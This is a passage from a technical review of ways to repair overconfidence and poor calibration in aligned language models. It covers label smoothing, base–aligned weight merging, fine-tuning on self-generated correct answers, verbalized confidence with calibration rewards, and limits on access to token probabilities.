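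CFT carried over more consistently, but part of its advantage on ARC comes from higher accuracy. Vicuna's accuracy there rose by 9.4 percentage points, while its ECE fell by 5.2. An overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same.

CFT also looks weaker on class-wise ECE, which averages the calibration error over all four option letters. On the original three sets, temperature scaling had a lower class-wise ECE than CFT for all four models, though on ARC, CFT did better for three of them. The study reports no measure of discrimination.

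A second version of CFT also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. It sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the top probability towards that accuracy. With this version, Llama's accuracy on the original sets rose from 62 to 83 per cent. The extra gain did not carry over to ARC, where Llama was no more accurate than with ordinary CFT.

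Xiao and colleagues explain the second version's higher calibration error with a theory that perfect calibration is impossible above some level of accuracy. No such limit exists when calibration is measured only on the chosen option, because ECE is always zero if every answer's confidence equals the model's overall accuracy.

### Preventing overconfidence during fine-tuning

Label smoothing, which reduced overconfidence in the multilingual study of SFT, had done the same in an earlier study in English. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the target probability for token $k$ is

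$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $y$ is the token in the training response. Both studies used $\beta = 0.1$.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets. These are the ECE values on MMLU, without and with smoothing:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
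|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Calibration also improved on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. The researchers trained on general instruction data and fitted nothing to these tests, so the method appears to work beyond its training tasks.

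Smoothing applies the same target to easy and hard questions, so it doesn't train a model to distinguish answers that are likely to be wrong. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the smoothed target for each wrong letter is only about 0.0000004. A model that matched the targets exactly would still put almost all the probability on one letter after its four letter probabilities were rescaled to sum to one. The lower ECE is therefore probably because training with smoothing pushes the letters' scores apart less strongly. Huang and colleagues report calibration error and accuracy for these models but not discrimination.

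Smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models much less than the 8-billion one. The researchers argue that a model with a narrow last layer can't produce large logit gaps over a large vocabulary, so it has less overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation, because it also has a narrow last layer and a large vocabulary but was the most overconfident of the three models in the table. The researchers attribute this to a cap on its logits, but under their formula a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

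The experiment also ended with SFT. Later preference training could undo some of the benefit, since DPO considerably worsened calibration in the Llama 3.1 model that Luo and colleagues tested.

### Mixing base and aligned weights

Model merging needs no further training. It combines the weights of a base model with those of its aligned version, in the simplest case as a weighted average:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

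Hu and colleagues mainly used a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and on ToxiGen, where a higher score means less toxic output:

| Aligned share $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
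| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even mix of the base and aligned models was more accurate than either model and halved the calibration error, but the resulting ECE of 0.27 is still high. The mix also lost much of the aligned model's ability to follow instructions and nearly all of its improvement on ToxiGen. Even a mix with only 10 per cent of the base model lost about two thirds of that improvement.

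Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model is no less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. But a developer who wants to replace an aligned model with a merged one needs to know how the merged model's safety compares with the aligned model's.

The drawbacks may differ between models. With Llama 3.1 8B, giving the base model a 10 per cent share of the merge lowered ECE on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 0.198 to 0.074 and left accuracy about the same. Merging is not fitted to a particular task, so all the tests were new to the method. However, the best mix for each test was chosen from that test's results. An even mix was a good default on several benchmarks.

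Merging also improved predictions of how groups of people answer survey and behavioural questions. On SimBench, which tests this, the best merged Gemma 3 12B model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one. The comparisons on exam questions use accuracy and ECE, so they don't show whether merging helps a user pick out the wrong answers.

The higher accuracy shows that merging does more than undo sharpening. This fits the view that post-training made some preferences worse, although averaging two sets of weights could also improve answers for unrelated reasons.

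### Training again on correct answers

One repair improved discrimination as well as calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034.

On classification tasks, the researchers measured confidence by rescaling the probabilities of the valid labels to sum to one. This step alone raised AUROC by up to 33.1 per cent compared with the raw probabilities, so some of the apparent problem comes from how confidence is calculated from the model's probabilities. On mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

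The training data included both the tasks and these questions about the model's own answers, so SFT gave the model examples of when it is right and when it is wrong, which temperature scaling cannot do.

For mathematics and trivia, the model generated its own solutions, and the researchers kept the correct ones for training. This preserved its usual way of reasoning. Training on these solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5 to 94.6 per cent, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1 per cent.

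Better discrimination can reduce the number of lookups a model needs. On TriviaQA, the researchers had the model look up reference text only when its confidence was low. It got 95 per cent of the accuracy gain from looking up every question, using 58 per cent of the lookups. The training data covered the tasks on which discrimination improved, so these improvements do not show that the model would recognise its errors on an unfamiliar task.

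Before the repair, the same model's confidence was close to zero when accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a threshold. Sharpening produces this pattern. But adjusting the temperature alone would hardly have raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 on these tasks, so the model's confidence lacked some information about its errors that further training could supply.

### Asking the model how confident it is

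Verbalized confidence avoids the option letters and works with any model that writes text. He and colleagues report that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found it better calibrated than token probabilities in aligned models. They also cite Xiong and colleagues, who found in the same year that measures based on agreement in meaning between sampled answers generally worked better than verbalized confidence.

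Later results are less favourable. Luo and colleagues compared average ECE on MMLU when confidence came from option letters and when the model stated it as a probability:

| Aligned model | Letters, uncorrected | Letters, after DACA | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 11.2% |

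Stated confidence was clearly worse than the letter probabilities only for Yi, and even there the results varied a lot between runs. The difference was negligible for Qwen3, and stated confidence was better for Llama. Luo and colleagues nonetheless describe stated confidence as significantly worse. The corrected letter probabilities were better than stated confidence in all four models, but the researchers did not apply a similar correction to stated confidence.

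If reading the wrong token had caused most of the overconfidence, the models' stated confidence should have been much better calibrated than their uncorrected letter probabilities. In these four models it generally was not. The comparison is imperfect, because training can teach a model to state high confidence as well as to give one letter a high probability.

Models that write long reasoning before they answer have a further problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, published in September 2026, sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The models' stated confidence was almost always one of a few high values, even when their answers were wrong. Fewer than 5 per cent of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

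A reward for good calibration corrected only part of this. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model changed how often it used its few favourite values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, without learning to give wrong answers lower values than right ones.

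After this training, the model's confidence still changed little with difficulty. Its success rate was 39.1 per cent lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500 test, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

The researchers trace the failure to how reinforcement learning explores. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating confidence value $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward, the gradient for the logit $\eta_i$ of that value is

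$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training barely pushes the model towards a value it almost never states, even if that value would earn a much higher reward. Suppose half of the model's answers to a question are right, and it states 0.95 in 99 per cent of its replies and 0.50 in the rest. The push towards 0.50 is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often.

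Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 responses to each training question and sets each response's confidence target as DCPO does, halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result. The training set has the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence target from every response but reasoning only from correct ones.

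Starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar. The 16 tests covered general reasoning as well as the mathematics used in training, which is some evidence that the improvement extends to new tasks. However, the improvement is in the number that the model writes, and it gives no reason to expect that the probabilities of the answer's own tokens are better calibrated.

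### Access to token probabilities

Many of these repairs require access to the model's weights. Merging requires the weights of both the base and the aligned version, and label smoothing must be applied during training. Setting a temperature requires only the token probabilities, so Luo and colleagues could correct GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through their commercial interfaces.

A provider can withdraw or restrict access to token probabilities from one model to the next. When Lovering tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, OpenAI returned them only with reasoning turned off. A correction fitted with reasoning off may not suit the answers that the same model gives after reasoning. Anyone relying on a corrected probability therefore has to check what the provider currently returns for the model and mode in use.

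Access to only the most likely tokens can also limit a correction. *Know When You're Wrong* read the 20 most likely tokens and treated all others as having zero probability. If "Yes" is among the 20 and "No" is not, the rescaled confidence in "Yes" is exactly 1. Temperature scaling cannot lower it, because the probability of "No" stays at zero at any finite temperature.
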